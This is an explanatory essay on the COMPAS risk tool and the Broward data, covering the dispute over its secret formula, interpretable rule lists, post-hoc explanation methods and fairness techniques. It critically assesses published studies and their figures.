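Some defendants in Broward had low violence scores despite serious criminal records. A man whom Rudin and colleagues call Brandon Jackel, a pseudonym, had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, and scored 1. Another man who scored 1 had been charged with attempted murder, and was later charged with kidnapping and armed sexual battery. Since only age can lower a score, and the score barely changes with age among older people, Rudin and colleagues argued that these scores "should be impossible" unless someone had entered data wrongly or left some out.

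That goes too far, because a flat curve means that age lowers a 60-year-old's score little more than a 55-year-old's, but on the same curve it still lowers his score by about 2.1 points more than a 20-year-old's. The 51-year-old in Northpointe's example falls in decile 3 despite his violent record, with no mistake in the data. The table of suspicious cases omits the defendants' ages, so some of them may be older men whose scores the formula lowered as intended. A score of 1 for someone with twenty-two arrests still deserves a check, but neither the public nor the defendant can make one.

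COMPAS inputs sometimes contain mistakes. Glenn Rodríguez found an error on his form only after a board had denied him parole, and he could not show that it had changed his score because he did not know how the formula used the answer. Input errors also occur with simple public tools. In California, someone typed the wrong criminal history into a short, published scoring system, and a court released a man whom police later accused of killing a bystander.

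The article says the score can also mislead judges because COMPAS ignores the current charge. A man with no record who was charged with kidnapping therefore received the lowest score. A judge who assumed that the score already reflected the kidnapping would give the charge too little weight.

### Northpointe's objections

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe, and Rudin, Wang and Coker answered them in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020).

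On the shape of the age effect, Jackson and Mendoza said the critics had mistaken "a clearly informal description" for a technical one, and that a guide for practitioners need not discuss how the software transforms its variables. Rudin and colleagues replied, "It is an equation!" Their argument is stronger, because Northpointe did not defend a linear age effect and could have explained in one more sentence of the guide that a year counts for more at 20 than at 50.

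Northpointe's objections to the details of the reconstruction were stronger. Rudin's team had argued that the curve captured the whole effect of age, because adding age to their models of the remainder of the score hardly improved them. Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that the models "without age" still included age at first arrest, which reveals a good deal about current age. Rudin's team answered that they could find no separate effect of age at first arrest, but this does not make the comparison valid.

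The most damaging correction to the analysis by Rudin and colleagues was that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges. When they redid the plot with arrests, a clearer lower edge appeared, and they accepted that cleaner data might reveal how the score depends on criminal history. Their claim that this dependence was weak therefore came at least partly from counting charges instead of arrests. They could fairly add that nobody would have had to guess if the formula had been public.

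Jackson and Mendoza also repeated equivant's objection to the figure of 137 variables. Rudin and colleagues granted that the violence score uses at most 26 of them, but asked why agencies should collect the rest, which include whether a person's mother was ever arrested. Another commentator, Greg Ridgeway, pointed to the needs assessment, but Rudin's team doubted that it requires all of the questions.

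Northpointe answered the charge of secrecy by saying that every agency using COMPAS "already has full access" to its variables and scoring process. The person being scored does not have that access, which was Loomis's complaint. The company described the model as logistic regression on a small set of transformed inputs, chosen according to criminological theory. Rudin and colleagues asked why anyone should go to court to protect such an ordinary model, or pay for it when models without the theory predict as well. They welcomed the news that Northpointe was seeking a patent, which would make the formula public. Less than a year later, the company was fighting Rudin's access to the formula in the New York parole case.

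Finally, Jackson and Mendoza doubted that Rudin's own method was simple, because it relies on an elaborate search. Rudin and colleagues answered that a defendant deals only with the finished model, so only the model has to be simple.

### Three rules

The search program is CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, which Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues introduced in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017). A rule list is a series of if-then statements in a fixed order. The first statement that fits a person determines the prediction, and a default prediction applies if none fits. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) notes that, for a given size limit, rule lists can express more than decision trees, which helps keep them short.

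CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

R = (share of people predicted wrongly) + λ × (number of rules)

The penalty λ stops the list from growing to fit chance patterns. Angelino and colleagues mostly set it at 0.005 for the Broward data and trained on about 6,217 people at a time, so an extra rule has to correct at least 31 mistakes to be included.

Finding the best list is difficult because there are so many possible ones. With 122 candidate conditions, such as "aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences", there are about 211 million ordered lists of four. CORELS avoids checking most of these by calculating the best result that an unfinished list could still achieve. Suppose that the best list so far has three rules and is wrong about 33.5% of people, so that R = 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350, and that an unfinished list of two rules already misclassifies 34.2%. Later rules apply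 only to people whom the first two do not cover, so they cannot correct those mistakes, and R can never fall below 0.342 + 0.010 = 0.352. Because this is higher than 0.350, CORELS discards the unfinished list and every longer one that begins with the same two rules.

Other bounds let CORELS discard more lists. A rule that applies to fewer than 31 people cannot correct enough mistakes to offset the penalty for adding it. If two unfinished lists contain the same conditions in a different order, CORELS keeps only the more accurate one. When people with identical recorded facts had different outcomes, any model must make at least as many mistakes as there are people in the smaller group, so CORELS counts those mistakes in advance. Once it has checked or discarded every list, the best one left is provably optimal. On problems of this size, finishing the proof usually takes about ten minutes. The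 proof covers only lists made from the candidate conditions and only the training data, so it does not guarantee the best predictions for new defendants.

Angelino and colleagues ran the search ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time. In seven of the runs, CORELS found this list or one much like it:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new offence.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new offence.
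3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new offence.
4. Otherwise, predict no new offence.

Two invented defendants show how the list works. Adam is 19, has no record and is charged with shoplifting. The first rule fits him, so the list predicts that he will reoffend, regardless of anything else about him. Ben is 24, has three prior offences and is charged with burglary. He is too old for the first two rules and one offence short of the third, so the list predicts that he will not reoffend.

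Many people would think these predictions should be reversed. Adam's lawyer could point out that his prediction rests entirely on his age and sex, and that a woman with the same record, or Adam himself at 21, would get the opposite result. Nobody could make that argument about a COMPAS decile, but the rule is still crude even though people can see why.

The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average when tested on the people left out of each search, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS with the cutoff at 5. Angelino and colleagues also tried eight other methods, including random forests and boosted trees, which combine too many small decision trees for a person to follow the calculation. No method's accuracy differed significantly from the rest. Each test group had only 692 people, so chance alone moved the results by nearly two percentage points, and the tests could have missed a real advantage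 of one point. CORELS was still about as accurate as COMPAS when it could use only age and prior offences, a result that Dressel and Farid later matched with a two-input formula.

This comparison, like Dressel and Farid's, covers only yes-or-no predictions. The list puts an 18-year-old man with no record in the same group as a man with 20 prior offences, so it could not replace COMPAS's ten deciles for ranking defendants.

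### Open rules and unequal errors

Rudin concludes from such results that when a decision can seriously affect someone's life, institutions should use a model that people can understand rather than a black box with an explanation added afterwards. Her premise is that the black box is no more accurate, so nothing offsets the harm of not understanding it.

New evidence from prisons supports the premise. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They compiled data on 17,542 releases, with 43 facts about each prisoner, and counted a return to prison for a new crime within five years as reoffending. They compared boosted trees with a scoring sheet that adds up whole-number points. Averaging the accuracy for reoffenders and for non-reoffenders among people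 released in 2019, the trees scored 70.7%, the sheet 70.0% and RisCanvi 55.3%. With the sheet, progress in rehabilitation could also never raise a prisoner's score.

Both this study and the Broward one used short tables of facts about each person. They provide good evidence about risk assessments that use this kind of data, but little about models that analyze medical scans or long documents.

COMPAS is also an imperfect example of the black box that Rudin opposes. If it is a logistic regression with a few inputs, as Northpointe said, a person could follow it once the company published the weights. The evidence would then support publishing them, but not necessarily replacing the model. Rudin's team argues that judges need to know how many points a score gives for age or past arrests before they can adjust it for something missing from the data, such as a defendant's progress in a drug programme.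 Publishing the existing formula would meet much of her case, because judges could get this information from it as well as from a new one.

Neither remedy would satisfy someone who objects to the racial gap in errors. Angelino and colleagues found almost the same gap with their rule list as with COMPAS, although the list does not use race. Even when they included race among the conditions available to CORELS, no optimal list used it. They attribute the gap to differences in age and criminal record, since Black defendants in the data had 4.4 prior crimes on average and white defendants had 2.6. An open rule that counts prior offences will pass on any bias in how police recorded them.

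Transparency would let a county council do more about the gap. The council could see that the third rule applies from the fourth offence, ask how many of those offences were driving with an expired licence, and change the threshold. But it would still have to decide which errors are acceptable. Rudin and colleagues want to prioritise transparency over other forms of fairness because it is easier to achieve. It is easier, but a wrong label can send a defendant to jail whether or not the rule is open.

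### Equally accurate models that disagree

In three of the ten searches, CORELS found a list with an extra rule, which predicts a new offence for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. That rule fits Ben, so whether he counts as a likely reoffender depends on which tenth of the defendants the researchers left out.

Statisticians call a collection of models with nearly equal accuracy a *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as all models of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's error. The choice of tolerance depends on the use. When models in the set give the same person different predictions, researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*.

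This also limits what anyone can infer about COMPAS from its scores. For each model of the scores that used race, Rudin and colleagues found another that was almost as accurate without it. The scores can therefore be explained without race, but this does not establish which model in each pair is closer to the real formula.

Scoring sheets that perform about equally well sometimes disagree only modestly. Singh and Castillo collected 78 sheets for Catalonia with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. Two sheets picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, even though their point values varied widely. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people, so for the other 30% or so the prediction depended on which sheet was used. Most of these people had scores close to the cutoff. Earlier studies found more disagreement on the Broward data, perhaps because they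 required only similar accuracy, while the Catalan sheets also had to meet conditions on fairness and rehabilitation.

One response is to make the models agree. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, trained many models on 6,172 people in the Broward file and kept the best 25. Their main procedure finds the two models that disagree most and, for the people they disagree about, checks which model was further from the actual outcomes of similar people held back from training. It then moves the worse model's predictions towards those outcomes and towards the average of all 25, and keeps the change only if the errors shrink. After many rounds, the rate of disagreement had fallen by 99.8%, and accuracy was 0.7% lower than that of a simple average of the models.

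Haghighat and colleagues suggest condensing the result into one interpretable model, which would be harder to challenge than any of the originals. This has both benefits and drawbacks for a defendant. Ben could use the disagreement between two good models to argue that the data do not settle his case. If a county merged them first, he would see a single confident answer, though the merged model would be no more accurate than the originals.

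Singh and Castillo's policy gives each person the lowest score that any of the 78 sheets produces, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. It would clear Ben if applied to the two rule lists. Among the 1,881 people released in 2019, it reduced the false positive rate from 43% for a single sheet to 28%, but raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. This means about 200 fewer harmless people labelled as likely reoffenders and about 77 more reoffenders missed. If the label meant staying in prison, the policy would be worthwhile as long as the harm of holding one person exceeds about 27% of the benefit of preventing one person's return to crime.

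## Explanation methods tried on the Broward file

Rudin wants courts to use models that people can read, but many other researchers try to explain opaque models instead. Their explanations are called *post-hoc* because a second method produces them after the model has made its prediction. Researchers often test these methods on the Broward file. They cannot run COMPAS itself, so they train their own model on the file and explain that one. Their findings may not apply to the scores that Broward defendants received.

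### Three ways to explain a prediction

In this hypothetical example, a model trained on the file gives Ben, the invented 24-year-old with three prior offences, a 0.75 chance of reoffending. The model labels anyone at 0.5 or above as higher risk. All the numbers for Ben below are also invented.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates the model near one person with a simple weighted sum. Patel (2026) describes the steps in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. LIME creates thousands of altered versions of Ben, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the most importance to the versions closest to him. The outcome might be:

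risk ≈ 0.75 + 0.13 × (priors − 3) − 0.02 × (age − 24)

For people similar to Ben, one more prior offence raises the risk by 13 percentage points and one more year of age lowers it by two. The approximation may be poor for a 60-year-old man.

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, starts from the average prediction and divides the difference between that and Ben's prediction among the facts about him. It uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised for sharing a joint payoff among players. Suppose that the model's predictions with and without each fact are:

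| Facts given to the model | Risk |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.45 |
| Age only | 0.56 |
| Priors only | 0.60 |
| Age and priors | 0.75 |

Adding age first raises the risk by 0.11, and adding it after priors raises it by 0.15. The average, 0.13, is the Shapley value for age. Priors add 0.15 if they come first and 0.19 if they come second, so their value is 0.17. The two values add up to the difference between 0.45 and 0.75. Being young and having priors together raise the risk by 0.04 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits this extra 0.04 equally between them.

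For more than two facts, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) give the general formula in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey:

value of fact j = sum over every set S of other facts of [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of facts, |S| is the number of facts in S, and v(S) is the prediction from the facts in S alone. The factorials give the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before j. Seven facts have 5,040 orders, so a common version called KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of combinations of facts.

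Most models cannot make predictions when facts are missing, so KernelSHAP fills the gaps with values from other people and averages the predictions. Filling the gaps this way can create very unlikely defendants, such as a 19-year-old with 22 arrests. LIME has a similar problem because it changes each fact independently, so both explanations depend partly on the model's predictions for unrealistic defendants.

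A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would reverse the prediction. If the LIME formula holds that far from Ben, his risk would be 0.49 if he had one prior offence or if he were 13 years older. His explanation could therefore be that he would be low risk with two fewer priors, or that he would be low risk at the older age. Both would be true of the model, so a method that reports only one directs his attention to either his priors or his age.

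### Scoring the explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes how the model behaves. This is easiest to check when the model is simple enough to read. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) used such a model in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark of six explanation methods. They trained a logistic regression on seven facts about each of 6,172 people in their COMPAS data, then compared each method's ranking of the facts with the ranking given by the model's own weights. The average rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.98 for LIME, 0.29 for SHAP and 0.01 for random rankings.

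This looks like a clear defeat for SHAP, but SHAP does not try to recover the weights. For a model that is a weighted sum, Thackshanaramana (2026) shows in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* that the Shapley value of a fact is:

weight × (the person's value − the average value)

SHAP gives a defendant of exactly average age a value of zero for age, however heavily the model weights age. It could therefore score badly on this test even if it calculated every value correctly.

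*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021) had produced the opposite ranking on COMPAS data. Its model added up a separate curve for each fact, so the correct answer was each fact's contribution to a person's total. SHAP's error was 0.000 and LIME's was 0.781. LIME describes the effect of a small change, while SHAP describes a contribution relative to the average. Each method had the lower error when the correct answer was the quantity it calculates.

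When researchers cannot read a model directly, they can test an explanation by changing the features it ranks highest and measuring how much the prediction moves. In OpenXAI's test on a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, the predicted probability moved by an average of 0.090 for LIME, 0.072 for SHAP and 0.035 for random rankings. Both methods were clearly better than chance at finding features that affect the prediction, but the test mostly made small changes to the features, which again favours LIME.

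It is also unclear what these models predict. OpenXAI describes its COMPAS data as covering people released on bail between 1990 and 2009, although the number of people matches ProPublica's sample exactly. Its models are right for 85% of people, while other methods are right for only two in three when predicting recorded reoffending in Broward, so OpenXAI's models are probably predicting something else. A comparison of explanation methods can still be valid, but the results should not be read as explanations of who reoffends.

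Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that several accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Sufficiency* measures whether the prediction stays the same when the model is given only the facts the explanation names, while *comprehensiveness* measures whether the prediction changes when those facts are removed. If a model can get the same information from adult priors or from a juvenile record, an explanation that names only adult priors does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that whoever picks a measure should justify it by what the explanation is for. A defendant deciding whether to dispute his list of priors needs to know how his score would change if the list changed, which neither measure tests directly.

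Researchers also check *stability*, meaning that nearly identical people should get nearly identical explanations. On OpenXAI's neural network for COMPAS, LIME had an instability of 15.2 on a logarithmic scale, worse than the 13.1 for random importance values. SHAP had 10.6, and Integrated Gradients, which uses the model's internal calculations, had 3.6. The gap is partly due to the test's design. LIME and SHAP rely on random sampling, which can make their explanations vary slightly, and the test changes people's data by only about a hundred-thousandth of each fact's range, so even slight variation can look large by comparison.

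Patel measured this random variation using a model of income trained on American census data. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when run again on the same people. Patel then kept the model fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age bracket. Depending on the brackets, SHAP's value for age changed greatly for 45% to 94% of people while the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed the same. The ranking of the facts hardly changed. Users of the Broward file face the same choice between exact ages and brackets, so they have more reason to trust a statement that age mattered most than one that age added 13 points.

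An explanation method can also work better for some groups than for others. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) proposes checking for this by comparing scores like these between groups, including racial groups in the COMPAS data. Agarwal and colleagues found such gaps between men and women in census data, and SHAP was among the methods with the largest gaps. Even a high faithfulness score is limited reassurance about the model, because Slack and others showed in 2020 that a biased model's explanations can be made to look harmless.

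### When explanations disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They mostly cared whether the methods gave the same top features, in the same order and with the same direction of effect.

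Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on a neural network trained on data about 4,937 defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of the facts were negatively correlated for some defendants, so a fact near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) repeated the comparison on COMPAS data and also found disagreement.

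*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that such disagreement is informative only if the methods calculate the same quantity, which they often do not. Krishna and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Two methods based on the model's sensitivity to small changes in its inputs agreed closely with each other, as did two that also use the person's own feature values, but methods from different pairs disagreed. A court that received one explanation from each pair could not tell from the lists alone whether either was wrong.

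The neural network in this experiment predicted whether COMPAS had rated a defendant high or low risk. One of its seven inputs was whether the defendant reoffended in the following two years, which COMPAS could not have used. An explanation could therefore be perfectly faithful to the network and still attribute a defendant's high score to a crime he had not yet committed when COMPAS scored him.

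Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations from this network to 25 people who worked in or studied machine learning. In 68% of the answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. In 86% of the responses about which one they would rely on, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a familiar method, or said they did not know. They chose KernelSHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

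Using a single explanation method does not remove the problem, because models can make the same prediction based on different features. Thackshanaramana gives the example of a defendant whom both a boosted-tree model and a logistic regression rate as high risk. SHAP attributes the trees' prediction mainly to prior convictions (38%) and the regression's mainly to age (42%). Across 24 datasets, Thackshanaramana compared 93,510 pairs of explanations from models that agreed on the prediction. The rank correlation between the explanations was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all pairs and 39.7% of the COMPAS pairs.

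Thackshanaramana attributes this mainly to the type of model. Trees can represent the extra risk of being both young and often arrested, like the extra 0.04 in Ben's example, while a plain weighted sum can only spread that risk over the separate facts. More data would not remove the difference. But the 39.7% probably overstates how often a defendant would notice it, because a correlation over a handful of facts can fall below 0.5 when only the minor facts change order.

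Each explanation can be correct for its own model. The two rule lists in the previous section gave different predictions about whether Ben would reoffend. Here, both models rate a defendant as high risk, but he would get a different reason depending on which model the county had bought.

### Advice that nobody can follow

Researchers often present counterfactuals as advice, which they call *recourse*. A rejected loan applicant might learn that paying off one debt would get the loan approved. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) defines a counterfactual as valid if it reverses the prediction, plausible if it resembles people in the data, and actionable if it changes only things the person can change.

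The counterfactual "With two fewer priors, low risk" is valid for Ben, and plausible, since many men of 24 have one prior offence. But Ben cannot undo two offences, and he can become 13 years older only by waiting. The network that Krishna and colleagues trained used age, sex, race, number of priors, type of charge, time spent in jail and later reoffending. By the time a defendant is scored, he can no longer change the first six, and any reoffending has not yet happened, so no counterfactual for that model could include a change he could make before the hearing.

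Some benchmarks let methods recommend changes that people cannot make. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 methods. For COMPAS, it holds age, race and sex fixed but allows criminal history to change, so a method can succeed by recommending a shorter criminal record. Popoola and Sheppard point out that people cannot act on past arrests. The benchmark can still show which methods find small changes efficiently, but success on this dataset is not evidence that the advice would help anyone.

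Part of the problem is that ProPublica's data leave out the answers COMPAS uses about drug problems, work and schooling, which a person can sometimes change. A counterfactual from the real formula might show someone on probation that a job or a treatment programme would lower his score, but such changes are easier for some people than for others. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) warns that the owner of a model could favour explanations based on facts that are harder for a disadvantaged group to change, and it calls deciding what counts as actionable a major open challenge.

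Counterfactuals are more useful to a defendant for checking the record. If Ben learns that two fewer priors would have made him low risk, he knows to check whether all three are his. Eric Loomis could see the answers behind his score but had no way to tell which mattered most.

### Explanations and human decisions

Even a faithful explanation may not improve the reader's decision. Daish and colleagues review two earlier studies in other settings that found little benefit. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and others found that explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's advice but no more accurate. Zhang and others found that explanations had no significant effect on trust and could make joint decisions less accurate. Misleading explanations can also do harm. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a study by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani found that they could fool experts into using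 racially biased models.

Researchers studying explanations and fairness had mostly asked people how fair an algorithm seemed to them, as Jonathan Dodge and others did in 2019. Daish and colleagues instead measured how fair people's own decisions were. They recruited 48 Americans with no special expertise, 12 each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The participants saw profiles of prisoners and decided whether to grant each prisoner parole. Every profile included a name, photograph, age, sex, ethnicity, current charge and criminal history.

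The researchers built the profiles from the Broward file but removed its racial differences in criminal history and reoffending. They copied each person's criminal history and whether they reoffended into four profiles, one each for a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. They gave each profile a name and age drawn at random from people of the same race and sex. If participants treated the groups differently, differences in the records could not be the reason. Drawing ages at random also broke the link between age and reoffending, one of the strongest in the original data, so participants who sensibly judged younger people to be riskier got little benefit from doing so.

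Each participant decided cases in three ways, in an order that varied between participants: alone, with advice from an AI, and with the same kind of advice plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. A line on the chart showed the AI's overall bias, and bars showed how much each fact contributed to it. Bias meant a gap in positive predictive value between the majority and the minority group, a definition close to Northpointe's standard. Unlike LIME or SHAP, the chart described the AI in general and did not explain the prediction for the prisoner on the screen.

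The results are averages per participant. Each gap is the absolute difference, in percentage points, between how a participant treated the two sexes or the two ethnic groups.

| | Alone | AI advice | Advice and bias chart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Parole denials that were correct | 45% | 53% | 63% |
| Gap in accuracy, by sex | 24 | 17 | 11 |
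| Gap in accuracy, by ethnicity | 27 | 17 | 11 |
| Gap in share denied parole, by ethnicity | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Gap in false positive rate, by ethnicity | 40 | 20 | 17 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 76 | 73 | 65 |

Daish and colleagues concluded that people made significantly fairer decisions with the charts than alone, for both sex and ethnicity, and marginally fairer decisions than with unexplained advice. The gaps in positive predictive value, the measure the charts displayed, also shrank, but not significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Participants found the version with charts harder to use.

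The number of decisions could explain most or all of the improvement. A participant working alone judged only four men and four women. For an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, luck alone would produce an average absolute gap of about 27 percentage points between the two groups. With eight people in each group, the gap would be about 19 points, and with sixteen, about 14. The reported gaps in accuracy are no larger than these. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation they ran before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers, but the gaps expected from luck fall almost exactly as the reported ones do. Giving participants the same number of cases in each condition would have avoided the problem.

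The rise in correct denials is doubtful for a similar reason. Half of the prisoners in each condition had reoffended, so if participants were right 60% of the time, more than half of their combined denials must have been correct. An average of 45% is possible only if individual participants' figures are distorted, perhaps because some people denied parole to very few prisoners. Overall accuracy did not improve with the charts.

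The experiment also used no real AI. The researchers balanced the advice so that it was right half the time, which made it useless for predicting reoffending, and they generated the charts from random numbers. This let them control how much bias participants saw, but participants could learn nothing from the charts about the prisoner or any actual model. When asked about the charts, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

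No judges or parole board members took part in the study. A board member might know more about reoffending, see real consequences and use the same tool for years, any of which could change how closely they look at a chart. The study's design is useful for testing whether explanations make people's decisions fairer, but its results do not yet show that they do.

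## The Broward file as a test for fair classifiers

Many computer scientists try to change a model's predictions so that labels or errors fall more evenly on different groups, and they often test their methods on the Broward file. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness from computer science conferences and workshops held between 2014 and June 2021. The COMPAS data appeared in 81 of them. Only Adult, a set of American census records on income, was more common (118). German Credit, a set of loan records, came third (35), and more than 100 other datasets appeared just once.

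Researchers probably use the file partly because it is free, small and known for a racial gap that a new method can try to close. Barenstein noted in 2019 that they mostly took ProPublica's files as they were, mistakes included. They still use the file for demonstrations. In *FairMon* (2026), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues used it to demonstrate a program that monitors a decision system and raises an alarm when the gap between two groups' error rates grows too large.

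### The usual experiment

A typical experiment starts from ProPublica's sample of 6,172 people and keeps the 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants, 5,278 in all. The researchers remove the COMPAS score because they want to build a new model rather than judge Northpointe's. They train the model on part of the file to predict whether a person will have a new recorded offence within two years, then test it on the rest. They report its accuracy and some measure of how its results differ between the two groups.

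Kher, Do and colleagues followed this recipe in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (October 2026). Their models used seven facts: age, sex, number of prior offences, three tallies of juvenile offences, and whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour. They trained on 3,166 people and tested on 2,112. Four standard models were right for 66 to 67% of the test group, about the same as COMPAS, the crowd and the two-input formula. Predicting no new offence for anyone would have been right for 53%.

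The share of people labelled likely to reoffend was 22 to 26 percentage points higher among Black defendants than among white ones. The standard models in *CAFP* (2026), which proposes a way of adjusting predictions, had similar gaps of 18 to 24 points. None of Kher's four models used race. When the researchers added race to one, accuracy rose by half a point and the gap grew by less than one point, so leaving race out of a model does very little to narrow the gap.

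Because the groups' recidivism rates differ, even perfect predictions would leave a 12-point gap in the share of each group predicted to reoffend. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) objected to statistical parity for this reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A method that reduces the Broward gap below 12 points must give some people labels that contradict their recorded outcomes.

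Kher and colleagues also deliberately mislabeled 40% of the white reoffenders in the training data as not having reoffended, then trained a model that could use race. Measured against the original records, the model was right for 64% of people, less than three points worse than the same kind of model trained on unaltered data, but its racial gap was 43 points instead of 23. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss a fault of this size, and one who had only the altered records could not measure it.

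### The same file, prepared differently

Other papers prepare the data differently, which changes what they measure. *Comparative Separation* (2026) keeps all 7,214 people from ProPublica's error tables and compares white defendants with everyone else. By ProPublica's counts, the COMPAS false positive rate was 19% among the 1,064 people who were neither Black nor white. Merging them with Black defendants gives a combined rate of 38%, compared with 45% for Black defendants alone. This reduces the gap with white defendants by a third, from 21 points to 14, before any fairness method is applied.

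The usual preparation of the file drops the 894 of 6,172 defendants who are neither Black nor white. These include all 509 Hispanic defendants, so results on the remaining data don't show how well a method works for this group, which COMPAS ranked less accurately. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, reviewed 280 experiments on many datasets and criticised both deleting small groups and merging them into an "other" category. Researchers often delete or merge groups for convenience, because many methods handle only two.

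Some papers do not compare races. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026), for example, compares men with women and removes race from the data given to the model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tests groups defined by race, age and sex separately, then by every combination of the three, and some of these combined groups contain few people.

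The inputs vary just as much. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) uses race and the COMPAS decile, which most experiments discard. *tensorFM* (2026), which is about prediction and not fairness, uses 14 fields, including race and time spent in jail, and sorts the numerical ones into five bins. Elzayn and Goldin used the version in AI Fairness 360, a software package that does its own standard cleaning.

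Papers that use the Broward file differ in which outcome they code as positive. *Synthetic Data Augmentation* codes reoffending as 1, so its true positive rate is the share of reoffenders whom the model correctly identifies. *Statistical and Structural Approaches* codes reoffending as 0, so its true positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the model correctly identifies. A claim to have equalised true positive rates would therefore be about reoffenders in the first paper and non-reoffenders in the second.

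How the outcome is coded matters most for *equal opportunity*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as a weaker form of equalized odds. It requires equal treatment only among people with the "advantaged" outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. In Broward, those are the defendants who do not reoffend. A researcher who codes reoffending as 1 and copies the formula will instead equalise the share of reoffenders who get the higher-risk label. Black defendants who do not reoffend may then be labelled higher-risk as often as before.

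The papers also hold back different shares of the data for testing. Kher's holds back 40%, *Comparative Separation* 50% and *tensorFM* 15%, so comparing their accuracies is a poor way to judge which method is better. Often a reader cannot tell what a paper did. In 47 of the 280 experiments, Simson and colleagues could not make an educated guess at which groups the researchers had meant to protect.

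### Changing the data or the training

Fairness methods act at one of three points: on the data before training, on the model during training, or on the predictions afterwards.

The best-known way of changing the data is *reweighing*, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012. It gives each person a weight, so that race and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data:

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome) ÷ (share of people with both)

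The researcher weights the data so that 47% of each race reoffended, then trains an ordinary model on it. With ProPublica's counts, each Black reoffender gets a weight of 0.91 and each white reoffender 1.18. Each Black non-reoffender gets 1.10 and each white non-reoffender 0.88.

To act on the training itself, a researcher can add a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that the model minimises. Kher and colleagues did this with a logistic regression. The penalty was a chosen number multiplied by the squared difference between the average predicted risks of the two races. They also tried the crudest change to the output, which is to move the cutoff for everybody until the gap is small enough. These are their results on the 2,112 test defendants:

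| Model | Accuracy | Gap in share labelled likely to reoffend (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees | 66.5% | 22.2 |
| Boosted trees, reweighed data | 65.7% | 19.6 |
| Boosted trees, cutoff moved a little | 64.6% | 15.5 |
| Boosted trees, cutoff moved a lot | 55.9% | 3.1 |
| Logistic regression | 67.1% | 26.2 |
| Logistic regression, penalty of 3 | 66.0% | 19.2 |
| Logistic regression, penalty of 10 | 63.5% | 15.0 |
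| Logistic regression, penalty of 100 | 57.5% | 6.4 |

Reweighing did little to close the gap. It makes the races reoffend equally often in the weighted data, but Black defendants still have more prior offences on average, and the model still predicts from those. The penalty can close most of the gap, but doing so lowers accuracy by nearly ten points, a large part of the model's original 14-point lead over a rule that labels nobody a likely reoffender.

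Moving a shared cutoff narrows the gap between the groups' shares simply because those shares cannot differ much when almost everyone or almost no one gets the label. The results in those rows also look better than they should, because the researchers set the cutoffs on the same people they tested them on.

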